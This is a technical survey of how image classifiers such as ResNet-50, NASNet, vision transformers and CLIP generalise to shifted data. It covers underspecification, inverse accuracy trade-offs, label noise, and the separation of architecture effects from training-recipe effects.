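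D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out images similar to the training images. If those networks behave differently on other images, the usual test gives no basis for choosing among them.

They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. In its early days, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1, so early case counts can't distinguish them. Yet in the standard model they use, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 1.5% with the second.

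The finding matters for any comparison that uses one public copy of each network, including most comparisons of VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and NASNet. On a single severe corruption, a difference of three or four points may come from the random seed. Averages over many corruptions should be steadier, because a copy that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on others. On ObjectNet, accuracy differs very little between copies compared with the drop of 40 points or more that ordinary networks show there. Even so, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of the validation pictures from the same classes.

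The same team tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, and the smaller number of those pictures didn't seem to explain this. A similar test of a network for skin conditions gave less convincing results. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of the difference.

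### A background that helps at home and misleads elsewhere

Underspecification does not rule out a network that does well on both ImageNet images and unusual ones. Sometimes, though, a feature that raises accuracy on ImageNet lowers it on unusual images.

Suppose a network has to tell ducks from hens. In the training photographs, 90% of the ducks are on water and 90% of the hens are on grass. On a farm elsewhere, the pattern is reversed, so the background points to the right bird only 10% of the time. The network judges a share w of the pictures by the background alone and the rest by the bird's shape. If shape gives the right answer with probability s, and the background gives it with probability c at home and c′ elsewhere, then

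accuracy at home = s(1 − w) + c·w

accuracy elsewhere = s(1 − w) + c′·w

| Network | Judged by background (w) | Shape accuracy (s) | At home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 85% | 45% |
| C | 100% | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| D | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

From A to B to C, the networks rely more and more on the background. They lose seven points of accuracy on other images for every point they gain on the original test set, so a plot of these three networks would show a falling line. D relies on the background as much as B does but recognises shapes better, and it is five points more accurate than B on both sets of images. C and D are equally accurate on the original test set but 40 points apart on the other images, which is another example of underspecification.

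More reliance on the background raises accuracy at home if c is greater than s, and lowers accuracy elsewhere if c′ is less than s, so the link between bird and background doesn't have to reverse for this to happen. If ducks and hens on the other farm stood on water and grass at random, c′ would be 50%, and C would still do much worse there than A. A real network weighs shape and background together in each picture, so the exact condition is different, but the same conflict arises.

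Whether the line rises or falls therefore depends on how the compared networks differ, as well as on the pictures. A researcher who tested only B and D would see a rising line and might not realize that both networks rely on a misleading background.

### Falling lines in real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where classifiers that detected tumours more accurately in images from the training hospitals did so less accurately in images from a new hospital. They used the Camelyon17 dataset and ten copies of a DenseNet-121 that differed in their random seed. They froze everything except the last layer, then retrained each copy's last layer with ten different seeds, for one to ten passes through the training images, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

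For nearly every copy, classifiers that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. The differences at the familiar hospitals were so small that the pattern is hard to see without enlarging the plots. To get more varied classifiers, the team trained 24 last layers at a time and minimised

L = L_class + λ · Σ gᵢ·gⱼ

L_class is the usual classification loss. The vector gᵢ measures how strongly each of the network's features affects the main score of layer i, and the sum runs over all pairs of layers and all training images. Two layers that respond to the same features increase the loss, so training favours layers that respond to different ones. For these classifiers, the plots clearly showed accuracy at the new hospital falling as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. In some plots, both rose at first before accuracy at the new hospital began to fall.

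Earlier studies could easily miss this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for exactly ten passes and put all ten DenseNet copies in one plot, the falling lines merged into a vertical band. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues found a similar band on Camelyon17 and reported no trade-off on any dataset. Many researchers also keep only the version of each network with the highest accuracy on familiar pictures. In the bird example, they would discard A and B before testing them on the other farm. Adding more architectures may not help, because different architectures often learn similar things.

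The team tested five more datasets and found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four. One of the clearest was in Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird pictures in which the link between bird and background is reversed in the test pictures. Another dataset contained only abstracts of research papers from different years, with no images. With school yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with only a small trade-off among the best networks.

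Camelyon17 is the main case in which accuracy on images from a new hospital clearly fell as accuracy on the familiar hospitals rose, without anyone building that reversal into the images. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that share frozen features and differ in one layer, and some of them were made different on purpose. Other methods have beaten the highest accuracies from these experiments on both the familiar hospitals and the new one, so the task itself doesn't force the trade-off. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are.

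### How wrong labels can reverse the line

A misleading cue doesn't always cause models with higher accuracy on standard test images to have lower accuracy on unusual ones. Sanyal and colleagues found that this happened in their experiments only when some training labels were also wrong and the network had memorised them.

Their first test used coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below five and the rest. The colour was a partial clue to the answer. The team gave some digits the wrong label, trained small networks until they made no errors on the training data, and tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link to colour. When few training labels were wrong, accuracy on these digits rose with accuracy on digits that kept the original colour link, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell.

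The second test used satellite images of 30 types of site, selected so that the region where a site was located was a clue to its type. It covered over 400 trained networks, including many versions of ResNet-50.

| Wrong labels added | All training images fitted | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | rises |
| Yes | Yes | falls |
| Yes | No | rises, but less clearly |

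Networks ended up in the last row because they were smaller, had stronger regularisation or stopped training early. Noise affected each label with a probability of 0.5, far above the rate of about a tenth in ImageNet's validation labels. The experiment therefore shows that a reversal can happen but doesn't suggest that ImageNet training causes one.

This happens because features that indicate the correct label can't help a network memorise a wrong one. If a picture of a bridge is labelled "airport", the network has to fit that label using irrelevant details, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Relying on these details does little harm on familiar pictures, but the details can change together in unfamiliar ones.

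They prove this for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift changes each feature by a random amount with spread σ, and on average it pushes the score in the wrong direction by γ per unit of weight. If C is the largest score before the shift, a correctly classified picture flips with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

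The bound applies only if the total push, at least kτγ, exceeds C. With weights of 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, each nuisance feature lowers the score by 0.05 on average. Ten features lower it by 0.5, which is too little for the bound to apply, but a hundred lower it by 5. Γ is then 8, so the picture almost certainly flips.

More training data can lower a classifier's accuracy on shifted data when some labels are wrong. In a simulation with 300 features, only one of which mattered, a larger training set with wrong labels contained more errors to memorise, so the classifier used more nuisance features. Its accuracy rose on familiar data but fell on shifted data. Without wrong labels, accuracy rose on both.

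### What a straight line can't test

These results raise a problem for test sets on which ordinary networks follow a tight rising line. If following a misleading cue greatly lowered a network's accuracy on such a set, networks that relied on the cue to different degrees should be scattered or lie on a falling line. A tight rising line means either that the cue still works in the new pictures or that the networks all depend on it in much the same way. Either way, the set is a poor test of whether a new method has learned to ignore the cue.

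An experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much test results depend on the choice of data. It used two sets of coloured digits in which colour agreed with the label and a third in which colour strongly disagreed with it. Standard methods scored well on the first two sets and poorly on the third. Adding another set in which colour agreed with the label left the worst score far from the typical one, while adding a second set with reversed colours brought the two much closer. An average over only sets in which colour agrees with the label would hide the failure.

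Teney and colleagues place ImageNetV2 at the mildest end of an informal scale of shifts, where better accuracy on familiar pictures brings better accuracy on new ones. This is a good argument against using the dataset to test resistance to misleading cues. But Recht and colleagues built it to detect overfitting, and a close copy of the original was the right choice for that.

ObjectNet is a harder case to judge. Its random backgrounds should lower the scores of networks that rely on backgrounds, yet ordinary networks with higher ImageNet accuracy still tend to score higher on it. This is probably because, like B and D, they differ more in how well they recognise objects than in how much they rely on backgrounds. If so, the trend is weak evidence about how a network trained to work differently would perform.

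### Six practical tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether networks that classify ImageNet more accurately are also better starting points for practical work. They chose six collections of images gathered for a particular purpose, not copied from the web. On each collection, they fully retrained 19 networks already trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, and searched extensively for the best training settings.

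The table shows five of them. VGG-16 is the version with batch normalisation. Inception-ResNet-v2 and PNASNet-5 are close relatives of Inception-v3 and NASNet, which the study didn't include. All scores are out of 100, but the measure differs between tasks. The slope is the number of points gained on the task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, among networks that score above 70% on ImageNet.

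| Task | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | PNASNet-5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.5 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 82.9 | |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 63.6 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 88.4 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 38.5 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 92.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 0.05 |
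| Cassava leaf disease | 82.6 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 0.00 |

Moving from AlexNet to VGG-16 improved results on all six tasks. After VGG-16, Fang and colleagues found little or no progress except on the animal and protein tasks. Even on the animal task, VGG-16 beat every other network except ConvNeXt-tiny, a 2022 design.

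There was hardly any room for improvement on the satellite images, but there was on the eye disease task. The winners of a public competition on that task scored 0.936 with a combination of networks, while a ResNet-50 from Fang and colleagues reached 0.896 with larger images, extra data and more varied training pictures. Those additions had raised scores by at least 0.03. A ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, did no better with the same additions, scoring 0.890.

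The small differences in the table call for some caution. The eye disease scores come from only 732 images, so a half-point gap in them is not meaningful. Nearly all the networks also received 256-pixel images on most tasks, smaller than the 299 and 331 pixels that Inception-v3 and NASNet normally use, which may have lowered the scores of related networks. But the method seems sound, because the same procedure showed a strong link between ImageNet accuracy and performance on CIFAR-10. That agrees with the earlier study by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, whose 12 image collections all came from the web.

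As in that earlier study, the networks learned new labels, so the results don't contradict the straight lines. They show that someone building a classifier for leaf disease can't expect a better result just because a network ranks higher on ImageNet. For four of the tasks, a network's average score on the other practical tasks predicted its performance better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

### Household objects around the world

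*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 trained classifiers on photographs of household objects from around the world. A soap dish or a stove, for example, may look quite different in Malawi and in Sweden. The photographs came from two datasets, and local residents took and labelled them. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six world regions. The team matched the objects to ImageNet classes.

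| Test set | Points gained per point on ImageNet | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |

Accuracy on DollarStreet also rises with ImageNet accuracy. It follows a line more closely than accuracy on sketches does, but the line is much flatter. At these rates, the 10.9-point gain in ImageNet accuracy from VGG-16 to NASNet would correspond to gains of about 13 points on ImageNetV2 and about 6 on DollarStreet.

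The average also hides differences between regions. On DollarStreet, the models did best on pictures from Europe and worst on those from Africa. The gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best model from the CLIP family, which learned from captioned pictures on the web. The gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa.

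Much of that increase must have come early, because if the strongest models have a gap of about 17 points, the weakest have one below 6, and ResNets already had one of 14.5. A constant shift in log-odds could produce such growth. If African pictures always lowered a model's log-odds by 0.7, the gap would be about 5 points for a model with 10% accuracy on European pictures and about 17 for one with 60%. So although the tripling means that people in Europe have gained more correct answers from the progress than people in Africa, it doesn't prove that newer models handle African homes worse relative to their general ability.

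The pattern was milder on GeoDE, where the gap between regions was 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and accuracy improved at similar rates across regions. Richards and colleagues found that better scores on standard test sets didn't predict a smaller gap there. The finding that the gap widened therefore applies to DollarStreet, but better models failed to close the gap on both datasets. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer on more representative pictures cut the gap by over two thirds on both.

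### When the trend is a safe guide

Most of this evidence is compatible with relying on the line. For shifts between sets of everyday photographs, the trend is among the most regular findings in the field, and even DollarStreet has a rising line. Clear reversals on images have so far appeared in tissue samples from a new hospital and in data where researchers had planted a misleading cue. Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, whose work Teney and colleagues summarise, gave two conditions that produce a line. Each picture should be about as likely to appear in the new set as in the old one, and a weaker network should seldom be right where a stronger one is wrong. Everyday photographs come reasonably close to meeting both conditions.

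The disagreement is mostly about how to choose a network for a new kind of picture. Miller and colleagues suggested that developers could often concentrate on standard accuracy, since accuracy on unusual images follows from it. Teney and colleagues answer that nobody knows in advance whether this holds for a given task, and that developers who follow the advice will discard the networks that could reveal a problem. Teney and colleagues have the better argument for hospital and satellite images, where higher standard accuracy has sometimes come with lower accuracy on new images. Standard accuracy is still a good guide for choosing a network to sort holiday photographs.

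The most useful check for a particular task is to look for a cue, such as a background, a camera or a region, that goes with the label in the training pictures, and to count how often the two occur together in the new pictures. Accuracy for each combination of label and cue, such as ducks on grass, then shows whether a network depends on the cue. For example, Yu and colleagues describe a set of celebrity portraits in which most blond people in the training pictures are women and most in the test pictures are men.

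If training records show that a network fits the label of every training image, including labels that are wrong, it must have memorised the errors. Results from several random seeds show whether a published score is typical, and results from different stages of training show whether accuracy on unusual images peaked before training ended.

A test on the new pictures is still necessary, but the first one can be small. With 400 labelled pictures, an accuracy estimate near 80% will be within about 4 points of the true value 19 times out of 20. That is enough to tell C from D in the bird example, but not to choose between two networks one point apart.

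## Network design against training recipe, 2018–2026

VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and NASNet differ in both architecture and training, so their public scores don't show how much each contributed to the progress. Researchers can separate the two effects by training several networks with the same recipe, or by varying the recipe for a single network.

### Several networks, one recipe

Kornblith and colleagues retrained 16 networks for their study of transfer, all with the same recipe, which left out label smoothing and similar regularisers. The 16 included the other three networks in the running example, but not VGG-16.

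| Network | Image size (pixels) | Public weights (TensorFlow) | Shared recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 299 | 78.0% | 78.6% |
| NASNet-A Large | 331 | 82.7% | 80.8% |

With public weights, NASNet leads ResNet-50 by 7.5 points. With the shared recipe, it leads by 3.9, so training seems to account for almost half of the original lead. But the shared recipe left out the regularisers, which probably put NASNet at a disadvantage because large networks overfit more easily. When Kornblith and colleagues restored the regularisers, NASNet reached 82.5%. They didn't report a ResNet-50 trained the same way, but if it had gained nothing from the regularisers, NASNet would have led by 5.6 points. NASNet also used larger images in every version, so even the 3.9-point lead isn't due to its layout alone.

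The same study also tested architecture without ImageNet weights, by training each design from random weights on each of the 12 other image collections. If the higher-ranked designs suited only ImageNet, they should have had no advantage on the other collections. On the collections with at least 10,000 images, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.86 with average accuracy. On the smaller ones the correlation was 0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance. When training started from the ImageNet weights and adjusted the whole network, the correlation across all 12 collections was 0.96.

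For some tasks, starting from ImageNet weights added little accuracy. On a dataset of 196 car models, Inception-v4 got 93.3% right when it started from ImageNet weights and 92.7% when it started from random ones. The main benefit was speed, since training from ImageNet weights took about 17 times fewer steps to get close to the best result.

The training recipe mattered most when Kornblith and colleagues froze the network and retrained only its last layer. With public weights, ResNet-152 gave the best average results on the new tasks, although its ImageNet accuracy was 76.8% and NASNet's was 82.7%. With the shared recipe, NASNet tied for first. They traced the difference to four features of Inception training that several later networks adopted: label smoothing, dropout, the auxiliary classifier, and batch normalisation without an adjustable scale. One plausible reason label smoothing hurts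 transfer is that it gives all 999 wrong classes the same target. Training then penalises a network for rating a picture of a tabby closer to "Persian cat" than to "teapot", and such similarities may be useful for a new task.

### ResNet-50 retrained

By 2021, better training methods had made ResNet-50's usual score badly out of date. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, retrained the unchanged architecture and reached 80.4% with 224-pixel images and no extra data. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a similar project that raised ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 80.9%.

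| Change to the recipe | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger batches and a new learning-rate schedule | 0.4 points |
| TrivialAugment | 0.3 points |
| 600 passes through the training images instead of 90 | 1.8 points |
| Random erasing, label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix | 0.9 points |
| Tuned weight decay | 0.5 points |
| Smaller training crops, averaged weights, repeated augmentation | 0.6 points |
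| Different resizing of the test images | 0.2 points |

TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen alteration to each training picture, and random erasing blanks out part of the picture. CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each covers. Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly towards zero.

The 1.8-point gain from longer training is misleading on its own. The PyTorch team notes that extra passes with the old recipe would have helped much less, because they help only when random alterations keep the network from memorising the pictures. The team also describes the list as an idealised version of a search that involved a lot of backtracking. That search used the validation set many times, which risked overfitting to it. To limit this risk, the team cross-validated some of its choices and checked that the recipe also worked on other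 networks.

The new recipe closed 4.7 points of the 6.4-point gap between ResNet-50's old PyTorch weights and NASNet. ResNet-152, a deeper design from the same 2015 paper as ResNet-50, reached 82.3% with the new recipe. That is 0.2 points below NASNet, and ResNet-152 used smaller images. This comparison favours the older designs because NASNet kept its 2017 recipe, but it still shows that a hand-made design from 2015 could nearly match NASNet's accuracy on the validation set.

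Differences between designs also shrank. ResNeXt-50 led ResNet-50 by 1.5 points with the old weights but by only 0.3 points with the new ones. This may be partly because the PyTorch team tuned the recipe on ResNet-50. The team says small adjustments would further raise the accuracy of the other networks.

As a result, the name "ResNet-50" no longer identifies a particular set of weights. PyTorch offers both the 76.1% and the 80.9% versions, and a program that requests the best available weights gets the newer one. Two papers that compare a new design with "ResNet-50" may therefore use baselines almost 5 points apart.

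### Whether the gains carry over

PyTorch reports only validation accuracy for the new weights. If the retrained ResNet-50 follows the trend of ordinary models, it should get about 69.7% on the new photographs of ImageNetV2, up from 63.3%. Taori and colleagues tested other ResNet-50s trained with parts of the same recipe, which gives an idea of what to expect. The ImageNetV2 scores below for the retrained versions are calculated from their effective robustness.

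| Training of ResNet-50 | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 63.3% | 41.6% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 65.1% | 48.2% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 65.9% | 44.7% |
| CutMix and FixRes | 79.8% | 67.1% | 43.4% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 65.4% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| *For comparison: ordinary NASNet-A Large* | 82.5% | 72.2% | 61.7% |

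FixRes adapts a trained network to the image size used in testing. Together with CutMix, it raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the validation set and by about 3.8 on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, but by only 1.8 on corrupted images. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 also rose in step with standard accuracy from VGG-16 to NASNet, so the retrained ResNet-50 from PyTorch probably does better on ImageNetV2 too. Its accuracy on corrupted images is hard to guess, because its training recipe includes both Mixup and CutMix, which had quite different effects on those images.

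Combining DeepAugment and AugMix had almost the opposite result, with nearly all of the benefit on corrupted images. On those images, augmentation alone made up five sixths of NASNet's 20.1-point lead over the ordinary ResNet-50. It also raised average accuracy under the four small attacks to 33.7%, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37.0% for NASNet.

The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix became more robust to the ImageNet-C corruptions without training on them. Taori and colleagues put its effective robustness on these corruptions at 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of them. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the network with DeepAugment and AugMix beat the trend by 10.2 points, but the method brought no such benefit on ObjectNet. Augmentation can therefore replace a better network for corrupted pictures and partly for drawings,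 but not for household objects in random positions.

None of this proves that NASNet's corruption score is due to its training. A new training recipe can give one network the same gain that another got from its architecture. To separate the two causes, one has to vary both the recipe and the architecture.

### Varying the network and the recipe together

Taori and colleagues' collection of models contains a small experiment comparing network design with training recipe. It includes ResNet-50 and the larger ResNeXt-101, each with ordinary training and with DeepAugment and AugMix.

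| Test | Training | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 | Gain from the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | Ordinary | 76.1% | 79.3% | 3.2 points |
| Validation set | DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 79.9% | 4.1 points |
| Corrupted images | Ordinary | 41.6% | 49.7% | 8.1 points |
| Corrupted images | DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.3% | 65.6% | 7.3 points |

The choice of network changes validation accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and augmentation changes it by less than one. On corrupted images, the larger network adds 7 to 8 points and augmentation adds about 16. These two gains are nearly independent, since on the log-odds scale the larger network adds 0.33 with ordinary training and 0.31 with augmentation. With both changes, ResNeXt-101 beats NASNet on corrupted images by almost 4 points, although it is 2.6 points less accurate on the validation set.

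The EfficientNets, a family of networks from 2019 onwards that share one design in several sizes, show a similar pattern. The large B7 version scored 84.3% on the validation set and 62.8% on corrupted images when trained with AutoAugment, an automatic augmentation method. With RandAugment, another such method, it scored 84.7% and 69.1%. The architecture was the same, but the RandAugment version was 0.4 points more accurate on the validation set and 6.3 points more accurate on corrupted images.

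Size also has a strong effect. Without such augmentation, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 43.8% for the smallest EfficientNet, B0, to 60.3% for B5, while standard accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.1%. The gap between the two accuracies narrowed from 1.43 to 1.18 in log-odds, so accuracy on corrupted images improved more than it would have with a constant gap. Part of NASNet's advantage on corrupted images therefore probably comes from its size and its larger input images. Larger EfficientNets also use larger images, so these scores don't separate the two effects.

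### Transformers and convolutional networks

From 2020, networks without convolutions became serious rivals on ImageNet. A **vision transformer** cuts a picture into square patches. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. In each layer it then computes three new lists for every patch i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for patch i is a weighted average of all the values,

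outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query. This operation is called attention. If the scaled scores for three patches are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A 3×3 convolution combines only neighbouring positions and always uses the same weights. In attention, the weights depend on the picture, and even the first layer can combine a dog's ear in one corner with its tail in another.

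Many researchers credited this mechanism with making transformers more robust than convolutional networks. *Out-of-distribution Robustness Evaluation of State-of-the-art Vision Models*, which compares 58 networks, objects that earlier studies often compared only a few and did so under unfair conditions. The table shows some of its results. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows much of its layout from transformers.

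| Network | Main operation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolution | 1.9% | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Convolution | 22.3% | 53.0% | 40.3% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolution | 35.8% | 51.7% | 38.2% |
| Swin | Attention | 39.4% | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| DeiT3 | Attention | 40.1% | 53.6% | 40.1% |
| VOLO | Attention | 41.0% | 48.5% | 36.1% |

The transformers in the table look far more robust than ResNet on every test, but the newer convolutional networks match them on drawings and sketches. The transformers keep a lead only on ImageNet-A, and that test's filter favours networks that differ from ResNet-50.

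The project concludes that robustness depends on training and the kind of shift as well as on architecture. It describes its training setup as unified, but its standard accuracy figures raise doubts about how well matched the networks are. EdgeNeXt, a small network, scores 71.2% on ImageNet and 51.0% on ImageNet-R, while CaiT scores 86.5% and just under 50%. The ImageNet and ImageNet-R figures probably come from different versions of the networks. If so, nobody can calculate effective robustness from them, and the table supports only the claim that good convolutional networks can match transformers on renditions.

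*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares architectures with more control over training, but it measures a different skill, resistance to altered images. The researchers retrained 40 pretrained versions of 19 architectures, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on each of six small image collections. They used two forms of adversarial training and three retraining schedules, which made 1,440 combinations. The training attacks changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. The tests also included other attacks and common corruptions such as blur and snow, to see whether resistance to one kind of damage extended to the rest.

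In a study of 40 network versions, convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, and networks that mix convolution with attention looked promising. This is further evidence against a general advantage for attention. But the versions differ in their pretraining images, so even this study doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Its unusual images are also all synthetic.

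### Eleven small networks on seven datasets

Starting every network from random weights removes the problem of unequal pretraining. Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) did this in *Beyond ImageNet* with 11 networks for phones, most of them with about 2.5 million parameters. They trained each one separately on seven image collections for 100 passes, with the same image size, optimiser and augmentation. Full ImageNet was too large for this, so they used Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, instead.

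To rank the networks, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores on each collection so that the worst network had 0 and the best had 1. A network's **xScore** is then

xScore = G − λV

where G is its average rescaled score and V is the variance of its seven scores. With λ = 0.5, EfficientNet came first with 0.96, ahead of ConvMixer, another convolutional network, with 0.85. MobileViT, which includes attention, came third with 0.80, and ConvNeXt came last with 0.07.

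The networks' ranking on Imagenette matched their ranking on some image collections much better than on others. The published accuracies give a rank correlation of 0.64 with dog breeds, 0.58 with CIFAR-100 (tiny images in 100 classes) and 0.20 with skin lesions. Every network learned each task from that task's training images, so these results show how well a design suits new tasks, not how a trained classifier handles unusual pictures. The low correlation for skin lesions agrees with what Fang and colleagues found for practical medical tasks.

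ConvNeXt came last, although a larger ConvNeXt was the best network on the animal photographs of Fang and colleagues. The design may work badly at such a small size, or it may need different training. MobileViT received a learning rate ten times lower than the others because it is more sensitive, so one setting didn't suit every design. TinyNet was second on CIFAR-100 but last on dog breeds, with 29.6% against EfficientNet's 63.8%. Because the failure was isolated, it was probably due to unsuccessful training rather than the architecture.

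The xScore can also exaggerate small differences. All 11 networks were within 3.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and spread over 34 points on dog breeds, but rescaling gives both collections equal weight. One point on CIFAR-10 therefore counts about ten times as much as one on dog breeds.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A fair comparison of architectures needs the same training images and labels, similar amounts of computation, and no pretraining that only some networks received. The input size should also be equal, because the same blur removes less detail from larger images. The medium-sized NASNet that Zoph and colleagues built to match Inception-v3 meets most of these conditions, but its published results cover only the validation set.

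The training recipe is harder to hold fixed, because identical settings can favour the network they were first tuned for, as PyTorch's recipe may favour ResNet-50. Giving every design the same tuning budget is fairer, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* did tune its settings for each combination. But then the networks no longer share one recipe, and some of the difference between them may come from the settings that the search happened to find. Training every network with several recipes, as in the comparison of ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, shows whether the ranking depends on the recipe.

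Each combination also needs several random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, and accuracy on severely pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across them. If two designs each vary that much between seeds, it takes about 11 copies of each to estimate the difference between them to within 2 points with 95% confidence. Fewer copies should be enough when accuracy is averaged over many corruptions.

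Existing experiments only roughly separate the effects of design and training recipe for the four networks of the running example. Under the recipe of Kornblith and colleagues, design, network size and image size together account for at least half of the gain in standard accuracy from ResNet-50 to NASNet. The gain on ImageNetV2 should divide similarly, because new recipes and new architectures both moved networks along nearly the same line relating standard accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. The gain on corrupted images cannot yet be divided this way, because an augmentation method can improve a network's score on them by 16 points without moving it along that line. The division is least certain for the step from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, because the matched comparisons do not include VGG-16.

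## Training on web-scale data, 2020–2026

Nearly all the networks compared so far were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Changes to their design or training recipe moved them along the trend line for new photographs, but rarely above it. The first networks to rise well above that line were trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their accompanying text. Researchers disagree about the reason, partly because sketches and blurred snapshots are rare in ImageNet but common on the web.

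### Small gains from more pictures

Taori and colleagues' collection includes 30 models trained on much more data than the usual training set contains. The table shows their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which is their accuracy beyond what the trend predicts.

| Network | Training pictures | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes of the full ImageNet | +2.1 points |
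| ResNeXt, several versions | 1 billion from Instagram | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million from a private Google collection, plus ImageNet | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same Google collection | −0.2 points |

The number of pictures doesn't explain this order. The ResNet-152 was trained on the full ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, at most a twentieth as many as the ResNet-101 was trained on, yet the ResNet-101 didn't beat the trend at all. The gains are also small, and chance may account for part of them, since ordinary copies of ResNet-50 differ by 1.1 points from one training run to another. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, extra data brought gains of up to 29.1 points, though again not for every model.

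Shrinking ImageNet had left effective robustness unchanged. This makes sense if variety is what matters, because a random half of ImageNet has the same mix of pictures as the whole. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter, or that size may help only once a network is already very accurate on the original kind of picture.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

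A much larger effect appeared in 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training). The network learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text, without a fixed list of classes.

It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so a program can calculate how similar a picture is to a piece of text. In training, the task is to find the text that belongs to a picture among 32,768 random ones. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and text j, the probability that the model assigns to text j is

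p(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and of 0.20 and 0.10 to two others, and τ is 0.05. Its own caption then gets a probability of 87%. Training adjusts both networks to raise that figure, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. This is the "contrastive" part of the name. OpenAI found it 4 to 10 times more efficient than training a network to produce the caption itself. Even so, the best model took two weeks on 256 GPUs.

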